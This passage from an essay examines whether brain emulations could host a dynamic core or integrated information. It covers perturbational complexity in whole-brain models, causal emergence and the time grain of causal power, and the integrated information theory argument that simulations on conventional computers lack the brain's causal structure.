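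Ketamine may be difficult for other measures too. Luppi, Uhrig and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown*, estimated integrated information between pairs of brain regions from scans of blood flow. This measure fell under anaesthesia in people, macaques, marmosets and mice, and ketamine was among the drugs that lowered it in macaques. The species and the measure differ from those in the human PCI experiments, so the results do not directly contradict each other.

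The model's scores can be compared between states within the model, but they are also hard to compare with a person's. The human index runs from about 0 to 1, but Goldman's and Sacha's teams divide the number of patterns by the entropy of the digits without rescaling the result, so nobody can check whether their simulated wakefulness passes the threshold of 0.31. They also calculate a value for each simulated trial instead of averaging the trials first. A strict cut-off for the 1s excludes most background noise, but any that remains can add patterns that the human procedure would remove.

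### Tuning a model to respond like a waking brain

Two other rate-based models show how much the connections between regions matter. Breyton and colleagues simulated 84 regions, this time including some beneath the cortex. Their equations track each region's average firing rate and average voltage. They varied the strength of all long-distance connections together and compared the complexity of activity after a stimulus with its complexity in the same simulation without one.

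At a coupling strength of about 0.55, a stimulus could make the activity up to five times as complex. With much weaker coupling, the regions behaved almost independently. With stronger coupling, they settled into a fixed pattern, and a stimulus changed little. The largest increases in complexity thus came between the two extremes that Tononi and Edelman's complexity measure was meant to exclude.

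Near the same coupling strength, the simulated regions also regrouped most often, a property that Breyton and colleagues call fluidity. In the recordings of spontaneous activity, fluidity was higher during wakefulness than under anaesthesia for every volunteer given xenon or propofol, though the results for ketamine were inconsistent. This looks promising for a theory in which the core's membership keeps changing, but a core should form and change faster than the periods over which the team measured. They measured complexity over 10 seconds after each stimulus, and fluidity in windows of 3 seconds in the model and 1 second in the recordings.

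The fivefold increase is also the largest value that Breyton and colleagues report across many starting states and stimulated regions. In the same range of coupling, some stimuli broke up the existing activity and reduced its complexity.

Gaglioti, Cardinale and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent complexity and rhythms in evoked and spontaneous dynamics*, used a finer map that divides the cortex into 998 regions. Each region has equations for its average voltages, and an S-shaped curve converts the excitatory voltage into a firing rate. Regions send each other only this rate, after a delay that depends on the connection. The simulation updates every 0.1 milliseconds, and the team averaged its output over 1 millisecond.

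The researchers stimulated 27 places in the model's right parietal cortex for 2 milliseconds, in 200 trials, closely following the procedure used in humans. With the default settings, the response was stereotyped. After they tuned the model, partly by tripling the strength of its long-distance connections, the response became widespread and complex. Tuning also changed the resting rhythm from 21.6 cycles per second to a strong rhythm of 11.7, close to that of a relaxed person.

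This is the clearest demonstration that simulated brain regions exchanging only firing rates can produce responses that are both integrated and differentiated. It is weaker evidence that a brain emulation would do so without special adjustment, because the team chose settings that produced complex responses, and the same equations failed with other settings. Ideally, an emulation's settings would come from measurements of the person's brain.

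Even a model based on real patients may poorly separate healthy people, minimally conscious patients and unresponsive patients. *Nonequilibrium brain dynamics elicited as the origin of perturbative complexity* calculates a related index by disturbing individual nodes in models of these three groups. The index averaged 130 for the healthy group, 122 for the minimally conscious and 116 for the unresponsive, with standard deviations of 22 to 28. If the values follow a bell curve, a random value from the healthy group would exceed a random value from the unresponsive group only about two times in three.

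### Asynchronous by assumption

Goldman's and Sacha's models can't be used to test whether a core needs spike synchrony, because their equations assume there is very little of it. The derivation treats neurons as independent once their current rates are known, which is most reasonable when firing is irregular and weakly correlated. The models show what the brain could do if its neurons worked this way.

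The results do count against the idea that a core needs widespread synchrony of any kind. In Goldman and colleagues' model, the regions' rates were more closely correlated during simulated sleep, when the index was low, than during wakefulness, when it was high. This agrees with the argument about propofol, reported by Edelman and Gally, that widespread slow rhythms stop areas from doing different things.

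Population-rate models can be less accurate for brief, fast synchrony. Goldman and colleagues warn that their model is imprecise for rhythms of 40 to 80 cycles per second and probably doesn't suit the study of "transiently communicating assemblies". A dynamic core is close to being such an assembly, though on a larger scale. Bossard and colleagues describe an earlier model of a single cortical circuit with T at 5 milliseconds. It matched the average activity of the spiking network it was derived from, but missed that network's tendency to respond strongly at about 50 cycles per second. Lumer, Edelman and Tononi's simulation, where synchrony within 4 milliseconds changed firing rates, had rhythms in the same range.

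Breyton's model avoids part of this objection because it uses the exact rate-and-voltage method that Bossard and colleagues review, which can follow fast transients. However, that method assumes that all the neurons in a region influence one another, which is not true of real neurons.

A direct comparison would require two versions of the same whole-brain network, one with spiking neurons and one with population rates, connected in the same way and given the same pulse. If the rate version had a lower index, the modellers could then add fast population rates or the variance equations and see whether either restored it. Sacha and colleagues compared spikes with rates in a local circuit of 10,000 neurons, and the two gave similar results for when the circuit would lose its self-sustaining activity, but they modelled the whole brain only with rates.

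### The same score from a different core

An emulation and the person it copies could both have an index of 0.5 and still have cores with different members. For example, if the whole pattern of responses moved to the corresponding places in the opposite hemisphere, the table would contain the same rows in a different order, and the index would hardly change. Tononi and Edelman's theory links an experience to a particular cluster and the states available to it, so having the same index can't show that the emulation has the original's experiences.

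The units are also much larger than the theory's. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so each of 68 regions represents an average of about 235 million. Dividing the cortex into groups of 10,000 neurons would require 1.6 million units. A 68-region model could reproduce the index and still lack nearly all the distinctions between experiences, such as those between seeing two faces that activate the same region.

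Finer models take more computation. Bossard and colleagues show that if the share of connected pairs stays the same, the work of simulating connections between regions grows with the square of the number of regions. Going from 68 units to 1.6 million would then multiply that work by about 550 million, although real groups connect to a much smaller share of the others. The work of tracking how every population's rate varies with every other's can grow even faster, with the cube of the number of populations.

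The cortical models also lack a thalamus, which Edelman and Tononi include in the core. *Cortico-thalamo-cortical interactions modulate electrically evoked EEG responses in mice* reports that signals between cortex and thalamus help determine the complexity of the response to stimulation. A version of the index averaged 45.5 in 31 awake mice and 16.5 in the same mice under the anaesthetic isoflurane. Luppi and colleagues describe experiments in which electrical stimulation of the central thalamus woke anaesthetised macaques and restored integrated information across their brains. A model without a thalamus might produce the right index value through stronger connections within the cortex, and so have a different core from the brain it represents.

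A complex response also doesn't prove that signals return to where they started, because a disturbance could spread outwards along many one-way routes, reach different regions at different times, and still produce a table that compresses badly. The fibre scans behind these models don't show which way signals travel, so modellers usually connect regions in both directions. Removing one direction from each connection, while keeping the total input to each region the same, would test whether the high index depends on reentry.

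Researchers could also look for the core itself. *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures* already calculates neural complexity from the firing rates of neurons grown in a dish. Researchers could do the same with the firing rates of regions in a whole-brain model, using the 200 milliseconds after a pulse over many trials. They could then use the cluster index to find which regions belong together. If the model and the person's recordings produced the same clusters after stimulation at many sites, that would be much stronger evidence for a shared core than two similar scores.

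## Finding the time grain at which a system has most causal power

Anyone who calculates neural complexity or the cluster index must choose the length of the time interval. Tononi's later integrated information theory replaces that choice with the rule that the right interval is the one at which the system has the most causal power over itself. If someone could apply this rule to a brain, they would learn whether the timing of spikes within, say, a tenth of a second can affect experience.

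### From correlation to perturbation

A system has causal power over itself to the extent that its present state constrains its own past and future states. Correlations can't establish this. Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, therefore bases his measure on interventions. To find out how much one half of a system, A, affects the other half, B, an experimenter would make A's units produce every combination of outputs equally often and record how B responds. The effective information from A to B is the mutual information between those random outputs and B's responses:

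EI(A→B) = MI(A; B), with A's outputs set at random

Since the experimenter controls A, neither B nor an outside source can make A and B vary together. Unconnected neurons that share a fluctuating firing rate have positive integration but zero effective information, because making one fire does not affect the others.

Tononi considers every way of cutting the system in two and, for each cut, adds up the effective information in both directions. Integrated information, Φ, is the total for the weakest cut, which he finds after correcting for the size of the parts. Two units that copy each other have a Φ of 2 bits. Two separate pairs like this, taken as one system, have a Φ of zero, because no information passes between the pairs. Tononi calls a set of units a complex if its Φ is above zero and it isn't part of a larger set with higher Φ. He proposes that complexes are the things that have experiences.

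Φ depends on how long one waits for a response. A tenth of a millisecond after someone stimulates half of a brain, nothing in the other half has changed, so Φ is zero. After 100 milliseconds, different stimuli have had time to produce different effects. Much later, activity depends less and less on the stimulus. Tononi therefore expected Φ in the brain to peak at tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

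### Why a coarser description can win

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) recounts that he and his co-authors introduced a theory in 2013 in which a coarser description of a system can have more causal power than a finer one. In this theory, that can happen even when the finer description covers every neuron at every millisecond and so contains everything in the coarser one.

Suppose a system has eight states, seven of which lead at random to one another and one of which always leads to itself. If an experimenter sets the system to each state equally often, the effective information between its present and next states is only 0.54 bits, because most transitions are noise. Grouping the seven noisy states into one leaves two states, each of which always leads to itself. This raises the effective information to 1 bit, because the detail lost by grouping is random.

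Degeneracy, in which many states lead to the same next state, has a similar effect because the present state then carries little information about the past. In *Intrinsic units*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026) give a minimal example that uses the theory's current measure, φs. It has two units, A and B, both off. If both are on, each has a 0.95 chance of being on at the next step. Otherwise the chance is 0.05, except for a unit that is off while its neighbour is on, which has a 0.06 chance.

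Replacing the signals between A and B with noise shows how much they depend on each other. When both are off, each has a 0.95 chance of staying off. With a random signal from its neighbour, that chance drops only to 0.945, so φs is only 0.005.

The alternative is to treat the pair as a single unit that is "on" only when both A and B are on. An "on" pair stays on with a probability of 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and an "off" pair stays off with a probability of 0.997. If one sets the pair to "on" and "off" equally often, it is off at the next step 54.7% of the time, and in 91.1% of those cases it was off before. The pair's power to specify its own cause is then

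0.911 × log₂(0.997 / 0.547) = 0.788

The same calculation for its effect gives 0.863. In the theory, φs is the smaller figure, 0.788, which is more than 150 times its value for the separate units.

Grouping can also extend over time, but a longer step doesn't by itself increase causal power. If a single unit keeps its state with a probability of 0.9 at each step, the probability that it will be in the same state two steps later is only 0.82. William Marshall and colleagues conclude that a single unit never has more causal power over a longer interval. A system can have more causal power over a longer step when its mechanism takes several steps to operate. Marshall, Larissa Albantakis and Tononi describe such a system in *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (2016). It has two AND gates, each fed by two copying gates. An AND gate that is off reveals little about its inputs, since three of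 the four possible input patterns turn it off. But over two steps, each AND gate and its copying gates together act as one large copying gate. Treating the six gates as two units over two steps raises Φ from 0.215 to 0.639.

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* extends the rule to every grain, from brain regions down to quarks and from minutes down to microseconds. The theory assigns experience to a system only at the grain that gives the highest value.

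### Is the extra causal power real?

The gain depends on how the experimenter perturbs the system. In the eight-state example, setting the system to each state equally often puts it in the noisy group seven-eighths of the time. The two-state description then has 0.54 bits of effective information, exactly as much as the eight-state description. It reaches 1 bit only if the experimenter sets the system to the eighth state half the time.

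Scott Aaronson criticised causal emergence along these lines in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) concedes that average mutual information doesn't rise at the coarser scale when states are weighted by how often they naturally occur, but replies that the gain appears in many other measures of causation, because grouping states corrects for noise. Hoel has since called the original theory incomplete, partly because it relied on effective information, though he argues that this measure understates the gain.

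Marshall and colleagues' procedure is open to the same objection. They set a coarse unit to each of its states equally often, regardless of how this affects the components. A defender could reply that if the pair in their example is one unit, "on" and "off" are its only possible states, so they deserve equal weight. That is reasonable if one already accepts that the pair is one unit, but the comparison of φ values was supposed to establish this.

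### What can count as a unit

Earlier versions of the theory tested only whether the whole system was integrated, so a researcher could group unrelated neurons into a single unit. Marshall and colleagues now require each coarse unit to be integrated itself, and more integrated than any smaller system one could build from its components.

They illustrate this with four units, each with a φs of 0.024 on its own. Two of them with no connection have a joint φs of zero, so they can't form a larger unit. A very weak connection raises the value to 0.005, which is still too low, so the pair needs a strong connection to be eligible.

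One can calculate a population rate for any set of neurons, but a thousand neurons that merely receive the same input aren't a unit under the 2026 rule. The strongly connected neuronal groups in Edelman and Tononi's hypothesis are better candidates for units, though a smaller cluster within a group might be more integrated than the whole group.

A coarse unit must also have exactly two states. Marshall and colleagues argue that a third state would bring in causal power that belongs to a finer grain, from the mechanisms inside the unit. But "on" and "off" need not refer to an average level of activity. In one of their networks, eight units form two groups of four, and the state of each group depends only on what its output unit does over two steps. The highest φs for any set of the original units is 0.135, but with the two groups as units it is 1.118.

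A unit with a long time grain can still change state at every fine step, because its state depends on the most recent stretch of activity, as a moving average does. A unit with a grain of 30 milliseconds could therefore switch on 1 millisecond after its last change. A model that updated everything in separate 30-millisecond steps could not reproduce this timing.

### Low firing, high firing and bursting

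Supporters of the theory have imagined that causal power in the cortex peaks at about 100 milliseconds, with groups of neurons as units and three states for each group: low firing, high firing and bursting. If so, two spike patterns that both count as high firing would make the same contribution to experience. Fine timing could still matter by pushing a group from one state to another. For example, partial synchrony raised the firing of Salinas and Sejnowski's balanced neuron from the equivalent of about 3 spikes in 100 milliseconds to nearly 7, perhaps enough to move the neuron from low firing to high.

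The 2026 rules don't allow three states. Marshall and colleagues instead suppose, for illustration, that the units are minicolumns (narrow vertical columns of neurons in the cortex) with a grain of about 30 milliseconds, roughly the gap below which people perceive two stimuli as simultaneous. Changes in spike timing or firing rate that leave a minicolumn in the same state would not affect experience. If the line between "off" and "on" lay at 10 spikes per second, a change from 20 to 40 would make no difference.

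It would be a mistake to conclude that a grain of 100 milliseconds favours firing rates. Suppose that in each 100-millisecond period, a sending group is quiet, fires scattered spikes, or fires the same number of spikes in synchronous volleys. If only the volleys are effective, a receiving group might become active with a probability of 0.1 after quiet, 0.3 after scattered firing and 0.9 after volleys. If timing doesn't matter, the probability might be 0.9 after either kind of firing. There are two natural ways to define the sender's "on" state, and effective information favours a different one in each case:

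| The sender is "on" when it | Effective information if volleys are more effective | Effective information if timing doesn't matter |
|---|---|---|
| fires at a high rate | 0.21 bits | 0.53 bits |
| fires in volleys | 0.40 bits | 0.15 bits |

If volleys are more effective than unsynchronized spikes, a definition based on rates combines two kinds of firing with different effects, which makes the receiver's response look more random. The definition with the most causal power then depends on synchrony, although the grain is still 100 milliseconds. Marshall and colleagues explicitly allow a unit's state to depend on the exact sequence of activity within its grain.

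If the theory is right, this makes Lumer, Edelman and Tononi's jitter experiment evidence about experience. The more the brain works like their simulation, the less causal power a unit defined by its firing rate will have, and the more likely it is that the grain with the most causal power involves precise timing. A full calculation would also need to include the receiver's influence on the sender and the weakest cut through the whole system.

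### Searching for the grain in a brain

Nobody has computed the time grain at which any brain has most causal power, so the figures of 30 and 100 milliseconds are guesses. Tononi's 2004 argument for minicolumns is a reasonable place to start. Neurons in a minicolumn share inputs and outputs, and they may affect the rest of the brain much more when they fire together than when various combinations of them fire at different times. He expected Φ to be extremely low if the units were whole brain areas, which would make the 68-region models much too coarse. In 2021, *Consciousness and complexity* still listed the grain of complexity in space and time among the problems for future experiments.

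Leung and Tsuchiya (2022), in *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings*, looked for a timescale at which Φ peaks in electrical recordings from the brains of awake and anaesthetised flies. The ratio of waking Φ to anaesthetised Φ was highest at 5 milliseconds, but Φ itself did not peak. In the theory, the grain of experience is the one with the highest Φ, so the ratio doesn't identify the grain of a fly's experience. It does suggest that a few milliseconds can be a useful timescale for separating waking from anaesthesia in flies.

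A direct search would require perturbing the brain at several grains. Researchers might use light to activate single neurons and then whole groups, record the responses, and check whether describing the system as neurons or as groups made the responses more predictable. They would also have to replace the signals crossing each possible division of the system with noise. This is just about conceivable for a small patch of cortex, where it could at least show whether groups have more causal power than single neurons.

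An exhaustive search is out of the question because there are too many ways to define a unit. If a unit has k components with two states each, and its grain covers τ steps, the number of possible definitions of "on" and "off" is

2^(2^(kτ)) − 2

The number of definitions rises from 14 for two components over one step to about 10^77 for four components over two steps, and a minicolumn has many more than four neurons. The calculation also requires the probability of every transition, including transitions from states the brain never enters naturally.

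### Silent neurons and replayed firing

The dynamic core is an active process, whereas integrated information also depends on what the units would do in circumstances that don't arise. The two theories can therefore have different implications for silent neurons.

Suppose a person looks at a grey picture for half a second while the groups of neurons that respond to colour stay silent. In another trial, a drug briefly disables those groups, and activity elsewhere in the brain is identical. If experience depends only on the process taking place, the two trials should feel alike. Under integrated information theory they should feel different, because the complex includes silent neurons that could have fired but not disabled ones. Tononi writes that "both active and inactive elements count".

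Some support comes from people with damage to the colour areas of the cortex, who can lose colour so thoroughly that they don't understand what is missing. This is quite unlike watching a black-and-white film. But lasting damage also changes activity in the rest of the brain, so these cases are far from equivalent to the experiment with the drug.

Edelman and Tononi require a core to have a very large repertoire of states, but it can enter only a few of them in half a second. The repertoire must therefore include states that don't occur during the experience, which makes it hard to treat experience as purely a matter of what is happening at the time. A defender could reply that activity over many trials samples the repertoire, which is how researchers estimate neural complexity in practice.

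The theories agree about replay. *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (Balduzzi and Tononi, 2008) describes four units that count in binary from 0000 to 1111 and then start again. In one version, the units' next states depend on one another's present states. In the other, each unit replays its own stored list of states, independently of the others. The activity is identical, but integrated information is 0.19 or 4 bits in the interacting version, depending on the state, and always zero in the replay.

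No measure based on activity alone can distinguish the two versions. Neural complexity is zero for both, because every pattern occurs equally often and the units therefore look independent at each moment. Measures with a time lag would also give both versions the same value.

If a device recorded every spike in a person's brain for one second, then blocked all communication between the neurons and made each one fire at the recorded times, C_N would be as high as before. But the neuronal groups would no longer stimulate one another, so there would be no reentry and no dynamic core. This is one reason to treat high complexity as necessary but not sufficient for a core.

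The most famous objection to integrated information theory also concerns a system that does nothing. Balduzzi and Tononi show that a square grid of XOR gates, which switch on when an odd number of their inputs are on, has as many bits of integrated information as it has gates along one side. A grid of a million gates has 1,000 bits, whatever state it is in. Aaronson objected that the theory implies a large enough grid would be more conscious than a person, even if all its gates stayed off. *Fixed Buckets Can’t (Phenomenally) Bind* repeats this argument. Balduzzi and Tononi had pointed out that grids integrate information inefficiently, but a large enough grid would make up for that. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious.

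The dynamic core hypothesis avoids this conclusion, since the activity of an idle grid never varies and its neural complexity is therefore zero. But the hypothesis is also less informative. If high complexity is necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, a researcher who finds it in an emulation still can't conclude that the emulation is conscious. Integrated information theory gives an answer for any system whose causal structure is known, although many people find some of those answers impossible to believe.

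The disagreement about silent neurons matters in practice to anyone building a brain emulation. A model with firing rates fitted to recordings could reproduce everything the brain did during them but respond wrongly to other inputs. This error wouldn't affect a dynamic core unless those inputs occurred. If integrated information theory is right, it could change the emulation's experience immediately.

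### Simulated brains and physical ones

If integrated information theory is correct, finding the right grain would not be enough to make an emulation conscious, because a conventional computer that simulates a brain has the causal structure of a computer rather than a brain.

Balduzzi and Tononi illustrate the reasoning with a logic gate that fires only if all eight of its inputs fire. Drawn as a single component, the gate gives the system 8 bits of integrated information when it fires. If engineers build it from two-input AND gates, the signals have to pass through a bottleneck, and the value falls to 1 bit. Both versions give the same output for every input and differ only in the physical arrangement that produces it.

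A computer typically stores the state of each simulated neuron in memory, and a processor reads the stored values and calculates the new ones. If the memory cells for each neuron are treated as a coarse unit, nearly all the simulated connections disappear from the calculation of causal power. This happens because, under Marshall and colleagues' rules, a component that passes on the effects of one unit can't also pass on the effects of another. If the processor passes on the effects of neuron 1, the signals it receives from every other neuron's memory cells must be replaced with noise. Counting the processor itself as a unit would produce a hub with many memory cells around it, which looks nothing like a cortex.

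The best argument against the theory's conclusion is that in a simulation, unlike a replay, changing the stored value for any neuron changes the values for the others just as it would in the brain. Someone who believes that experience depends on these relationships will think it doesn't matter whether the signals share a processor. Tononi and his colleagues would reply that a system has causal power only through its physical components, and that a simulated neuron is a way of describing those components. Measurements of the computer's behaviour can't settle this dispute, because it is about what counts as a cause.

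If Tononi and his colleagues are right, an emulation on an ordinary computer would not have the brain's experiences, whether it used rates or spikes and however accurately it reproduced the activity. The dynamic core hypothesis has no comparable rule. Its measures give the same values for the simulated groups whether or not they share a processor. Its definition of reentry was written for populations of living neurons, so it is unclear whether two simulated populations really stimulate each other.

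Neither theory rules out conscious machines. Tononi concluded in 2004 that building them should be possible, and in 2011 Edelman, Gally and the psychologist Bernard Baars wrote that there was enough evidence to consider designing and building a conscious artefact.

Such a machine could have a separate circuit for each neuronal group, with wires arranged like the fibres of the cortex and thalamus, and voltages that represent population rates. These circuits would physically exchange rates, so the argument about shared processors would not apply. They would still have to integrate quickly enough, and have enough distinct states, to form a dynamic core. Integrated information theory also requires the right causal structure at the grain with the most causal power, which might be single transistors over a few nanoseconds. In that case, the machine would have the wrong causal structure even if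 its circuits exchanged the same rates as the groups in the brain.
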